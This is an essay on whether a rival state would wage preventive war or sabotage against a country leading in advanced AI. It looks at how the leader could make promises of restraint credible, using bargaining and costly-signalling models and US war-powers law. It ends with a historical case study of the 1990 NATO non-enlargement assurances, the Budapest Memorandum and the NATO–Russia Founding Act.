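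Bargaining becomes more complicated when the two sides are dividing a source of power, as land often is and as chips are now. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the refusal led to war. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, finds that such bargaining need not end in fighting if small transfers cause only small changes in military strength. Instead, one side keeps making demands just too small to fight over, and the other keeps accepting them.

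This will do little to reassure a rival that fears dominance. If each piece of territory adds a lot to its owner's strength, the weaker state in Fearon's model keeps making concessions until it has almost nothing left, and at some point it may prefer to give up its sovereignty without a fight. That outcome is peaceful, but it is the one the rival feared. Slow, steady growth in the leader's AI power might produce something similar.

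Fighting becomes possible when a state's strength jumps, for example when it takes a mountain pass that makes an invasion easy. Powell shows that the jump has to be fairly large if war does lasting damage. If fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, control of the pass has to raise a state's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. Few mountain passes would raise it that much, but an AI system that could disarm an opponent probably would.

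*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) goes further and lets states negotiate directly over the means of winning a war. In its basic model they never fight, however large or rapid the expected shift, because the rising state can give up enough capability today to make its future restraint believable. Chadefaux's historical examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States, whose economy would soon have let it outbuild the Royal Navy, called the conference, and the agreement involved scrapping 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Another example is the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, which put two materials essential for war under a common authority but, unlike the Treaty of Versailles, left Germany free to grow. The authority could fine members but had no force to compel them. Chadefaux thinks its monitoring was still valuable because it would have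 given other members early warning of any sustained breach.

Some of his examples are less attractive. After Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire in 1769 alarmed Austria, Russia helped restore the balance by letting Austria take part of Poland. A bargain over AI between the leader and the rival could also come at the expense of third countries.

Chadefaux also lists reasons why such bargaining fails, and several fit AI uncomfortably well:

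- Skill, morale and knowledge are hard to hand over. He replies that they matter mostly in combination with material resources, which states can limit. The reply carries over to AI as long as good methods still need a great deal of compute. If researchers found a way to build superintelligence with few chips, it would fail.
- Some capabilities come all at once, like a first nuclear weapon. The rising state may then have to choose between a concession too small to calm the other side and one so large that it becomes the weaker party and has reason to be afraid itself.
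- Power often comes from the same source as prosperity. He doubts that China would slow its economic growth simply to reassure its neighbours. A leader that capped its AI would also be giving up medicines and profits.
- The rising state may care less about the future than the declining one, and then it won't make large concessions now for the sake of peace later.

Because of this difference in patience, Chadefaux suggests that the most dangerous pair is a rising democracy, whose leaders think about the next election, and a declining autocracy. That closely matches the United States as leader and China as rival. He admits that nobody can directly observe how much a government values the future, so this is a conjecture. Agreeing to share the benefits before anyone knows who will win would avoid some of the haggling, but the winner would still have to honour the deal.

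### How likely a preventive attack is

If power shifts led to war as readily as they do in the example, it seems there would have been many more preventive wars between great powers. Historians disagree about how many there were. A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy argues that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves. Fearon's view of 1914 is closer to Levy's. He thinks fear of Russia made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

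The Cold War is a hard case for the theory. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did, could see that its advantage would shrink, and did not attack. But in a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that it might then have to consider starting the war at the best moment. Powell takes this as evidence of a different commitment problem, which can arise without a shift in power. A state may prefer to fight if staying armed for ever costs more than a war would. A rival that could keep up in AI only by spending a huge share of its income on data centres every year might eventually reason the same way.

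Chadefaux answers a similar objection about pre-emptive wars, which states start because they expect an imminent attack. He says such wars are very rare, perhaps because states negotiate over their power earlier or quietly avoid growing in ways that would provoke others. This is plausible but difficult to test, since a long peace would also fit the theory that power shifts seldom matter.

The source of power shifts may better explain the rarity. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, summarises work with Alexandre Debs finding that economic growth rarely causes large, rapid shifts, and that most come from a state's own military investments. If other states can see such an investment perfectly, they will threaten to attack and the state won't make it, so preventive war requires uncertainty about what the state is doing. AI fits this only in part. A large data centre is hard to hide,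 but its owner can easily hide the methods it runs inside. Companies also build most of the capacity for profit, so fear of provoking a foreign government may not be enough to stop them.

Patell and Guest, among others, also doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is attainable at all. This makes preventive action less attractive only if the rival shares the doubt, and the doubt must be quite strong to deter it. Let r be the rival's probability that superintelligence will leave it with nothing after the present period, and suppose that otherwise it keeps half of the prize. If it gets the whole prize now, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − r). This drops below 0.4, the value of fighting, once r exceeds one third. A Chinese official could therefore think that American dominance is unlikely and still conclude that preventing it is worth a war.

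War is easy to start in the example because the rival loses little by fighting. If it lost more than 0.4 a period, it would do better to wait, even if it were certain to end up with nothing. A nuclear war would surely do more damage than that. This is the best reason to think that an open attack on the leader's homeland is unlikely, and it also explains why Eisenhower's successors had less and less reason to consider one as the Soviet arsenal grew.

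A rival would lose much less by using sabotage. States have sabotaged, and sometimes bombed, the nuclear programmes of countries that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria, and a computer worm generally attributed to the United States and Israel wrecked centrifuges in Iran. The leader in AI could hit back, so the danger is smaller than these cases suggest. Sabotage also only delays the leader, whereas the winner in Powell's model keeps its gains for good. Even so, a delay of a few months could be enough for a rival to catch up or to force the leader to negotiate.

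The first two of Delaney's three estimates multiply to a 42% chance that China would act and set the American project back by at least six months. That seems high for anything resembling a war, but it is harder to dismiss for covert sabotage, because China would need only a moderate fear of dominance to think it worthwhile.

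## Which signals of restraint a rival can believe

A leader can back its promise not to dominate with what international relations scholars call a costly signal, an act that shows a state's intent because a state with other intentions would give up too much by doing it. Patell and Guest make the fullest attempt to apply this idea to advanced AI. They start with the hard case, in which the leader is certain to get a decisive strategic advantage, and ask what it could do beforehand to convince a rival that it won't use the advantage to trample it.

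A signal can give the rival information about what the leader wants, or it can change the leader's later incentives. In the hard case, signals that only inform are nearly useless, and signals that change incentives can work only if the leader stands to lose a great deal.

### Two obstacles

Patell and Guest call one obstacle the power shift problem. The leader has to signal now, but the signal has to stay credible after the leader has become far stronger. Forfeiting $50 billion would hurt any government today, but it might be trivial to one whose economy AI had multiplied several times over. Good behaviour is weak evidence for a similar reason, since a state's restraint while others can punish it shows little about what it would do if nobody could.

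The other obstacle is the type shift problem. In signalling models, a state's "type" is the set of traits that others can't see, in this case how much it would want to trample its rivals. The standard models assume that type never changes, but governments change at elections and officials change their minds. A rival may also expect the change to be for the worse, since dominance will look more attractive as it comes within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so their records reveal little about how they would use it.

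Patell and Guest calculate how much risk a rival can tolerate that a restrained leader will later turn aggressive. Suppose the rival loses 10 by fighting now and 100 if the leader later dominates it, and that a leader who is restrained today turns aggressive with probability p. The rival loses 100 × p on average by waiting, so it holds back only if p is at most 10%. If each year brings a 4% chance of such a change, the risk is about 8% after two years and 11.5% after three. A rival that expects the leader to need three years to become dominant would therefore attack now, even if it fully trusts the present government. If it would lose 60 by fighting, it could tolerate a risk of up to 60%.

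### The signalling game

In the game in Patell and Guest's appendices, the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive and decides whether to send a signal. The rival doesn't know which type the leader is, but it sees whether the leader sent the signal and then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gets its decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it against the rival.

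War costs each side 10, and peace counts as zero for both. Dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and it costs the rival 100. (The appendices use letters; these figures are only for illustration.)

Suppose the signal is a public promise of restraint, with a penalty of 5 for breaking it. A leader that refuses to promise reveals that it is aggressive, so the rival attacks, which leaves the leader with −10. An aggressive leader that promises, waits and then breaks its promise gets 100 − 5 = 95, so it promises. A restrained leader also promises, because it loses nothing by doing so. Since both types promise, the rival learns nothing from the promise, and it attacks if it already thought the chance of an aggressive leader was above 10%.

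A penalty of 50 doesn't help, since the aggressive leader still gains 50 by pretending. The penalty must reach 100 before that leader has nothing to gain from breaking the promise. The rival can then hold back without needing to know which kind of leader it faces.

This also limits the type shift problem, which Patell and Guest present as able to undo a promise backed by a penalty. If the penalty really is 100, a leader that turns aggressive in office has no more reason to break the promise than one that was aggressive all along. The problem remains if the penalty is too small, or if a later government values dominance more than anyone allowed for, for example at 150.

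### Four kinds of cost

Patell and Guest take their list of costs from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which adds installment costs and reducible costs to two kinds already known. The kinds differ in when the state bears the cost and in whether its later conduct changes it. The last two columns of the table show what an aggressive leader gets after pretending to be restrained, if the cost is 105.

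| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | AI example | If it dominates | If it keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow to use AI only in ways that respect other states' sovereignty | −5 | 0 |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | A large research programme on making AI models obey published rules | −5 | −105 |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | A permanent office that audits military uses of AI | −5 | −105 |
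| Reducible | Now, but it gets the payment back if it keeps its promise | A deposit of chips in a country that it doesn't control | −5 | 0 |

The aggressive leader does better to keep its promise when the signal ties its hands or carries a reducible cost. With a sunk or installment cost, it does better to dominate, because it bears that cost whether or not it keeps its promise.

Sunk costs do work as signals in other disputes. If two states quarrel over a province, the one that cares more about it will spend more on mobilising troops, so the spending shows which state is more likely to fight. In the AI game, the rival should fear the leader that cares most about the prize. A restrained leader would spend up to 10 to avoid a war that would cost it 10. An aggressive leader posing as restrained would spend up to 110, because it would avoid the same war and gain 100 afterwards. It would therefore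 match anything the restrained leader was willing to spend. Only the aggressive leader would spend 50, so a lavish gesture might even be a bad sign. Patell and Guest point out a further weakness in the research programme in the table. Developers and governments want obedient models anyway, so a rival would give the leader little credit for funding them.

Tying hands depends on someone punishing a broken vow. With reducible costs, the leader has already handed over the deposit, so the signal doesn't depend on voters or foreign governments being willing and able to impose a penalty later. But a leader that makes a deposit and is attacked anyway loses the deposit as well as what the attack destroys, and a deposit that is too small is worse than none. The deposit also has to be worth 100 to the leader after AI has made the leader rich, which is the power shift problem again.

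Quek's experiments support the same conclusion. High costs of all four kinds made signals more credible, but among low costs, only reducible ones did. The paper does not consider decisive strategic advantage, however, so its result doesn't show how large a deposit would have to be.

### When a signal can tell the two leaders apart

In the basic game, no signal separates restrained leaders from aggressive ones. Patell and Guest find a special case in which a promise does. Suppose an aggressive leader fears that if it leaves its advantage unused, the rival might build its own powerful AI and wipe out the lead. Holding back lowers its payoff by 20, and the penalty for breaking a promise is 130. It gets −30 if it promises and then dominates, −20 if it promises and keeps its word, and −10 if it refuses to promise and fights at once, so it refuses. A restrained leader promises and gets zero, so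 the rival can tell them apart.

For this to work, the leader's loss from holding back must be at least as large as its loss from war, and the penalty must be at least 110, which is more than restraint required in the basic game. A reducible cost can separate the types under similar conditions, but sunk and installment costs still can't. Separating the types leads to war when the leader is aggressive, because the rival learns this and attacks. In the basic game, a penalty of 100 prevented war with either type of leader.

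Kydd (2000) may offer another way to separate them. It models reassurance between states that distrust each other and finds that costly signals can work if trustworthy states will take more risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Patell and Guest's restrained leader gets nothing from peace except the absence of war. If cooperation with a trusting rival were worth 120 to it, through trade, science and lower military spending, it would accept a sunk cost of up to 130 to win that trust. The aggressive leader would still stop at 110 if it cared less for cooperation than for dominance, so a sunk cost of 120 would separate them. But a rival would have to believe that a peaceful leader values cooperation more than an aggressive one values ruling the world, and few governments would believe that without evidence.

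Kydd's example is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. Soviet withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe were costly signals in Kydd's sense, because they gave up positions that an expansionist Soviet Union would have wanted to keep. They would also have been hard to reverse, but a country leading in AI that made a similar sacrifice, such as closing foreign bases, might be able to take everything back once it had superintelligence. Soviet domestic reforms may also have mattered. American leaders' belief that the Cold War was ending closely followed those reforms, particularly the growth of liberal institutions that seemed likely to last. This suggests that a leading country can reassure a rival by changing its own laws and institutions.

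### Laws that make a promise harder to break

A promise to respect other states' sovereignty constrains a government only if someone will punish it for breaking the promise. Scholars call the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a promise an audience cost. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain from it. Foreign governments may be unable to punish a state once it has a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest expect that such a state would still have some reason to keep its word, because ruling as a tyrant might be less pleasant than prospering as an admired country, but that this probably wouldn't be enough to make a promise credible by itself.

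They suggest several changes to American law and practice that would make a promise of restraint harder to break. The most important concern the decision to launch a first strike, which they define as a pre-emptive attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used limited force without asking. The War Powers Resolution then requires them to report within 48 hours and to stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities", so the limit didn't apply. Government lawyers said the 2018 strikes in Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense, and the Trump administration took a similar position on the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme.

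Patell and Guest propose that Congress require at least consultation before any first use of force against another state. The wording would need care, because a first strike by autonomous weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, or that the president expects to last that long, so it might not have covered such a strike. Congress did not pass that bill or similar ones from 2021 and 2023.

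Covert action is perhaps the more likely way to exploit an AI advantage, and the law on it has larger gaps. The president normally has to inform the congressional intelligence committees before an operation begins. In "extraordinary circumstances" he can tell only eight senior members of Congress, and after 180 days he can renew that restriction. If he gives no prior notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase that Congress and the White House have long interpreted differently. Patell and Guest suggest a fixed deadline, an end to the 180-day exception, and notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees when an operation comes close to a use of force.

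New weapons built with advanced AI would probably fall under Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's strictest secrecy rules. For some of these programmes, the Secretary of Defense can leave information out of reports to Congress and brief only a few members of each committee. The Pentagon could bar this reduced reporting for weapons derived from AI and declare that it would use them only in response to aggression. These steps would also hint that such weapons were coming, which might alarm the rival. Patell and Guest think the gain outweighs this risk, since the hint would be weak evidence of a decisive strategic advantage. They worry that revising the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons could alarm the rival in the same way.

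Appointments can also reassure a rival if the people who oversee secret weapons or command forces have a record of caring about sovereignty and the measured use of force. But foreign governments may not notice that record, and the next administration can replace the officials.

In the game, none of these measures comes near a penalty of 100. A president who had just made the country supreme would hardly fear a dispute over notification. The measures may help more by involving more people in the decision. Suppose the rival sees a 0.4 chance of a president who wants to trample it and a 0.5 chance that Congress would agree. If the president can't act without Congress, the risk falls to 0.2 and depends less on any one election. This only works if the president obeys the law, and a Chinese analyst who had read the legal arguments about Libya, Syria and Iran would not count on that.

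### Whether rivals notice, and whether they care

The political damage a leader would suffer at home for breaking a promise reassures a rival only if the rival can see it. Khrushchev does not seem to have given much thought to how much backing down over Cuba would have hurt Kennedy politically. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) tested whether people notice this kind of damage to a foreign leader. They had 1,404 Americans read about a foreign country's dispute with the United States over a US military base. In one version the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force but took no military action, and in the other he neither made a threat nor took military action. People who read about the empty threat were 28.6 percentage points less likely than the others to think that the leader had his own people's approval. The drop was about the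 same for a dictator as for an elected leader. If this carried over from threats to promises, which the experiment didn't test, an autocratic leader could bind himself about as well as a democratic one, which would matter if China were ahead in AI.

Reputation abroad is the other possible source of a penalty. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power makes a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so, and that a strong state therefore needs a reputation for restraint more than a weak one does. In March 2018 they gave 1,028 Americans a scenario in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers, and says it looks forward to peaceful relations. They randomly varied whether China was the stronger power in the region and whether it had kept an earlier territorial deal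 with Vietnam or pressed for more.

China's record of keeping an earlier deal raised respondents' belief in its assurance by about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 4, and military superiority lowered that belief by about 0.2. Superiority raised belief in China's threat by about 0.45, while the record made no clear difference to it. Respondents were also about 13% less willing to resist China's demand if it had kept the earlier deal. So a state can look restrained without looking weak. The effects are modest, though, and the record alone explained only about 2% of the variation in belief in the assurance. Cebul and colleagues expect extra power to do more harm when a state's threats are already fully credible, as they would be for a leader close to superintelligence.

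Takei's *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (2025) used a harder test, with no crisis and no direct threat to the respondents' country. In May 2024, 1,515 Americans read that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up, and some also learned that this went against an earlier commitment to peace. This cut the share who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the drop was 5 points and not statistically significant. Rivals would probably judge a leader's broken promise more harshly than friends would. But Takei found few clear effects on other measures, such as trust and willingness to work with the country. People seem to stop believing a government that breaks its word but have little desire to punish it, and the game requires a substantial penalty.

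Cebul and colleagues distinguish two ways a reputation can help. It may show that a state has limited aims, which settles doubts about its intentions but doesn't make credible a promise that it will later have reason to break. Or it may be valuable enough that the state won't risk losing it, and then it acts like the penalty in the game. Only the second kind of reputation can address the commitment problem, and a decisive strategic advantage would reduce its value.

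The historical record, which a rival in AI would know, is mixed at best. After defeating Austria and France, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck took no Austrian territory and bound Germany in a series of treaties. For years this helped prevent an alliance between France and Russia, but his successors undermined the policy, a type shift of the sort Patell and Guest describe. When American troops crossed into North Korea in October 1950, Mao concluded that the United States was aggressive and dismissed its later promises of restraint. In 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar al-Gadhafi, gave up his nuclear programme after seeking assurances that Washington would not press for his removal, and in 2011 the United States joined the military campaign against him. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, finds that strong states' demands succeed only about a third of the time, and that they often fail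 because the target expects punishment even if it complies.

### When the rival is unsure

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is very hard to make credible if the rival is certain that the leader will get a decisive strategic advantage and wants to use it to trample the rival. But they add that a real rival is unlikely to be certain of either. In the model used in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, assurances are necessary only when war would follow without them, and a rival with doubts may already be close to waiting rather than going to war.

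In the game, the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 10%. If it is sure that the leader will get the advantage, it can wait only if it thinks the chance of the leader using it is 10% or less. But suppose the rival sees a 40% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the leader gets it if it is. The leader's overall chance of getting the advantage is then 20%, so the rival can wait as long as it thinks the chance of the leader abusing it is 50% or less.

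A promise also needs a smaller penalty when the leader doubts that an attempt at dominance would succeed. If the attempt would succeed only half the time, and the leader would lose 60 to retaliation if it failed, the attempt is worth 50 − 30 = 20 to an aggressive leader. A penalty of 20 is then enough to stop it. This holds only if the leader is still unsure when it has to choose. If its weapons tests first show that the attempt would succeed, the penalty has to be 100 again.

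New models and weapons tests could also remove the rival's doubts, perhaps quickly, so a leader that relies on those doubts would need stronger assurances ready. Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures, because each is weak alone. They also recommend regular diplomatic contact, so that the rival gets fresh evidence of what the leader wants and the leader can tell whether its assurances are working. In the example, the rival would wait if new laws, cautious appointments and one or two kept promises lowered its estimate of the chance of abuse from 60% to 45%. The same change would have made no difference if the rival had been sure that the leader would get the advantage.

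## What became of the 1990 assurances on NATO enlargement

In 1990 the United States and West Germany tried to reassure the Soviet Union, a rival that was about to become much weaker. They wanted it to let its ally East Germany merge with West Germany, and to let the united country belong to NATO, the military alliance led by the United States. During the talks, Western leaders told Soviet leaders that NATO would not move east. NATO has since admitted sixteen countries, three of them former Soviet republics. Russian leaders call this a broken promise, while Western governments mostly say that nobody made such a promise.

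### From Tutzing to the treaty

Hans-Dietrich Genscher, West Germany's foreign minister, introduced the idea in a speech at Tutzing, in Bavaria, on 31 January 1990, when he said NATO should rule out expanding its territory eastwards, closer to the Soviet border. He also proposed keeping East Germany outside NATO's military structures after unification. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, includes the American embassy's cable about the speech in *NATO Expansion* (2017), its collection of declassified records. On 6 February Genscher told the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, that his idea also covered states other than East Germany. He said that if Poland left the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, Moscow would need some assurance that Poland would not join NATO the next day.

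On 9 February the American secretary of state, James Baker, took Genscher's formula to Moscow. He wanted to convince the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that a Germany tied to NATO would be safer for the Soviet Union than a neutral one. He offered an assurance three times that NATO would stay where it was. In the best-known version, its jurisdiction and forces would not move "one inch to the east". Gorbachev said he would discuss this with his colleagues, but that a broader NATO zone was not acceptable, and Baker replied, "We agree with that."

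That same day Robert Gates, the American deputy national security adviser, put the proposal to Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB. Kryuchkov answered that Moscow would need guarantees even for the points it agreed with, because American arms control negotiators had taught it the importance of verification. As far as the published records show, no Soviet negotiator followed up on this remark by drafting a clause about eastern Europe.

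The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, had received two American letters with different wording by the time he met Gorbachev on 10 February. Baker's repeated the "one inch" formula, while President George H. W. Bush's offered only a "special military status" for East German territory. Philip Zelikow, one of the two officials who drafted Bush's letter, describes the change in Herbst, Zelikow and colleagues (2024), *European Security, NATO–Russia Relations, and the Post–Cold War Order*, a forum on Mary Sarotte's book *Not One Inch* (2021). Genscher expected both alliances to dissolve into a new security system for the whole of Europe, and Bush's staff had realised what that would mean for NATO. Other officials saw no practical way for the alliance to cover only part of a member state.

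Kohl used Genscher's formula anyway. In the Soviet record he says that NATO should not expand "the sphere of its activity", and in the West German record he adds that he means the territory of East Germany. He dropped the formula later that month, and he and Bush announced the new one after meeting at Camp David. The new formula still gave East Germany special treatment but no longer included a promise that NATO's jurisdiction would stay where it was, a difference that a listener in Moscow could easily have missed.

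On 12 September the two German states, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France signed a treaty on Germany. Until Soviet troops left, which was due to happen by the end of 1994, NATO could put no forces in the former East Germany, not even German units assigned to the alliance. After that, German units could move in, but foreign troops and nuclear weapons could not. The treaty set no limits on NATO in Poland, Hungary or any other country.

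### How Moscow lost its bargaining power

The Soviet Union's bargaining power came mainly from its more than 300,000 troops in East Germany. As one of the victors of 1945, it also had legal rights over Germany's future. According to the Soviet minutes that Kramer (2009) uses in *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia*, Gorbachev told his advisers on 26 January that he could drag out unification for at least several years and exploit "the presence of our troops" in the meantime. He expected any united Germany to be outside NATO.

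On 18 March East German voters gave a decisive victory to conservative parties that wanted fast unification. By early May Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev was telling him that Germany would be in NATO and that Moscow had no realistic way to prevent it. The Soviet Union also needed money, and in mid-July Gorbachev accepted NATO membership for the whole of Germany, largely in return for German financial support and the restrictions on East German territory. Gates later wrote that the Americans had been trying to "bribe the Soviets out of Germany".

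Gorbachev had also used his bargaining power on a demand the West would not meet. In *Meetings at the Crossroads*, Primakov (2015) recalls him suggesting to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that Moscow might make its troop withdrawal conditional on Germany leaving NATO. Primakov, who attended as a junior member and later became Russia's foreign minister, thought the West would never have accepted this. He believes that Western leaders gave the wider assurances to get the troops out, and that Moscow could have got them in a treaty if it had insisted.

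Kramer thinks Gorbachev didn't insist because it had not occurred to him that his allies might want to join NATO. Both accounts may be right. In early 1990 hardly anyone in Washington wanted new members in eastern Europe, so promising not to admit any would have seemed to give up little. Soon afterwards it would have meant giving up more. On 25 October, six weeks after the treaty was signed, the Pentagon suggested leaving "the door ajar" for eastern European membership, but the State Department objected and Bush sided with it.

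The German payments were easier to protect. Germany set them out in four agreements that autumn, and Kramer notes that it met all of them. Soviet troops were still in Germany while much of the money was being paid, so Moscow could have slowed their departure if Germany had defaulted. It had no similar way to enforce an assurance about Poland. In December 1991 the Soviet Union broke up, leaving Russia with an economic crisis and far less influence over its neighbours. Such a shift in power makes promises about the future hard to believe if people expect it, but in 1990 few people on either side did.

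### Did anyone make a promise?

Kramer says no Western leader promised anything about countries beyond Germany. In the records of 9 and 10 February, the discussion of NATO is about Germany, and no Warsaw Pact government was yet considering membership. The Hungarian foreign minister, Gyula Horn, was the first official to suggest closer ties with NATO, on 20 February. Soviet negotiators never raised NATO enlargement in the talks that led to the treaty, except as it concerned East Germany. Brookings (2014), an American think tank, reaches the same conclusion based on Kramer's work.

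Genscher's remark about Poland is the best evidence against the broadest form of this claim, that enlargement was not on the agenda in any capital. The National Security Archive adds that Baker never used the words "East Germany" in his assurances to Gorbachev, which would be odd for a careful lawyer if he meant only East Germany. But Genscher made his remark to a British minister, about an alliance he expected to disappear, so it is better evidence of what he meant than of what Gorbachev understood.

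A second group of historians, including Sarotte, thinks that Western leaders floated an offer that may have covered eastern Europe and then withdrew it. Sarotte rejects what she calls the "betrayal myth", pointing out that the treaty let NATO extend its protection eastward across the old border. She also argues that Washington moved too quickly in the 1990s from offering eastern European countries partnership to offering them full membership.

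Itzkowitz Shifrinson (2016), in *Deal or No Deal*, goes further and finds that American officials repeated informal assurances against expansion from spring through autumn 1990. Diplomats often rely on unwritten understandings, so he does not think the lack of a signed text settles the matter. In his view, the United States told Moscow it would have a place in the new Europe while quietly preserving its own freedom to act. At Camp David, Bush said of Soviet objections to Germany's membership in NATO, "To hell with that. We prevailed and they didn't." The remark is good evidence that he meant to win the argument over Germany, but weak evidence that he planned to enlarge NATO, since his administration decided against that.

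Trachtenberg (2021), in *The United States and the NATO Non-extension Assurances of 1990*, concludes that the Russian allegations are "by no means baseless". According to Garey's (2021) review, *Article Review 151*, he shows that officials already doubted the Warsaw Pact's future in early 1990, which undercuts the argument that nobody could have been thinking about its members. He also concedes there is little evidence that Gorbachev and his foreign minister took the assurances to cover all of eastern Europe. Unlike Shifrinson, Trachtenberg thinks the Americans did not intend to mislead them.

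Gorbachev's statements support both sides. In 1996 and 1997 he backed the Russian complaint. In a 2014 interview quoted by The American Interest (2018), he said that NATO expansion "was not discussed at all" around 1990, but he also called the later enlargement a violation of the spirit of the assurances given that year. NATO's official account is that no pledge was made and that individual leaders cannot commit the alliance, which decides by consensus. It is true that one leader cannot commit the alliance, but every existing member must agree to admit a new one, so a binding promise by the United States alone would have been enough to block enlargement.

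The clearest assurances about eastern Europe came after the treaty. In March 1991 the Soviet defence minister asked the British prime minister, John Major, about eastern European interest in joining NATO, and Major told him that nothing of the sort would happen. In July NATO's secretary-general, Manfred Wörner, told Russian legislators that he and 13 of the 16 members opposed expansion. Moscow had already given its consent on Germany, so it cannot have given it in exchange for these assurances. Wörner was also describing what governments wanted at the time, not promising what they would do later.

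So the case that the West made a binding promise is weak, but the Russian complaint has some basis. Over about eighteen months, many senior Western figures told Soviet leaders that they had nothing to fear from NATO, and a government told this might reasonably have felt misled afterwards.

### Enlargement and the Founding Act

Zelikow recalls that when the Bush administration left office in January 1993, none of its top officials yet favoured enlargement. Bill Clinton's administration at first preferred the Partnership for Peace, a programme of military cooperation open to Russia as well as eastern Europe. James Goldgeier's *Promises Made, Promises Broken* (War on the Rocks, 2016) examines what American officials told Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, about the plan in 1993. Yeltsin took it for a substitute for NATO membership. By the end of 1994, a handful of Clinton's officials had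 persuaded the White House to enlarge NATO. This was a type shift in Patell and Guest's sense, and it came less than five years after the 1990 assurances.

Yeltsin objected before NATO enlarged. In September 1993 he wrote to Clinton that the spirit of the 1990 treaty on German reunification ruled out extending the NATO zone eastward. He could appeal only to its spirit because it had no clause barring enlargement. His letter contradicts an article in Just Security that dismisses the supposed promise partly on the grounds that Yeltsin never raised it with his American counterpart. At a summit in Budapest on 5 December 1994, he warned Clinton and other leaders of a "cold peace". The National Security Archive (2021) blames the clash on domestic politics in both countries and on Clinton's attempt to enlarge NATO while keeping Russia as a partner.

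NATO then offered Russia new assurances in the Founding Act, which NATO and Russian leaders signed in Paris in May 1997. The alliance stated that it had "no intention, no plan and no reason" to put nuclear weapons in new member states, and that, in the current and foreseeable security environment, it would not permanently station substantial combat forces there. The two sides also set up a joint council where Russia could object but not veto. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and seven more countries followed in 2004, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

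The Founding Act was in writing, but as a political document it lacked the legal force of a treaty, and its wording left NATO a good deal of freedom. Nobody had defined "substantial", and the promise about troops depended on a security environment that either side could say had changed. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NATO rotated battalions through Poland and the Baltic states and argued that rotating troops were not permanent, which Russia disputed.

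### A written promise that failed

On the day of Yeltsin's outburst, he, Clinton and the leaders of Ukraine and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil, although Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its independence and existing borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and to consult if anyone questioned these commitments. Ukraine had sent all the warheads to Russia by mid-1996.

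In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, and in 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion. These actions broke a written promise that was signed at the highest level and reasonably clear about borders. President Putin suggested in March 2014 that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state, with which Russia had signed no binding documents. This excuse was legally weak, because a change of government does not normally cancel a state's agreements, but no court could compel Russia to accept that.

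The memorandum also gave Ukraine little recourse. When Ukraine asked for consultations, the Americans and British came, but Russia's foreign minister stayed away. The signatories had promised to go to the UN Security Council only if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and Russia has a veto there. American negotiators had insisted on "assurances" in the English text because they thought "guarantees" would imply a duty to send troops. The United States and Britain later sent weapons and imposed sanctions, but the memorandum did not oblige them to.

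The four assurances differ in more than whether someone wrote them down.

| Assurance | Form | Subject | Protection against breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and Kohl's words, February 1990 | Spoken | NATO moving "eastward" | None | Dropped within weeks |
| Treaty on Germany, September 1990 | Binding treaty | Troops and nuclear weapons in the former East Germany | Soviet troops still there until 1994 | Largely undisputed |
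| Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | Signed memorandum | Ukraine's independence and borders | Consultation | Russia broke it in 2014 |
| Founding Act, 1997 | Signed political document | Nuclear weapons and large permanent forces in new member states | A joint council | Disputed since 2014 |

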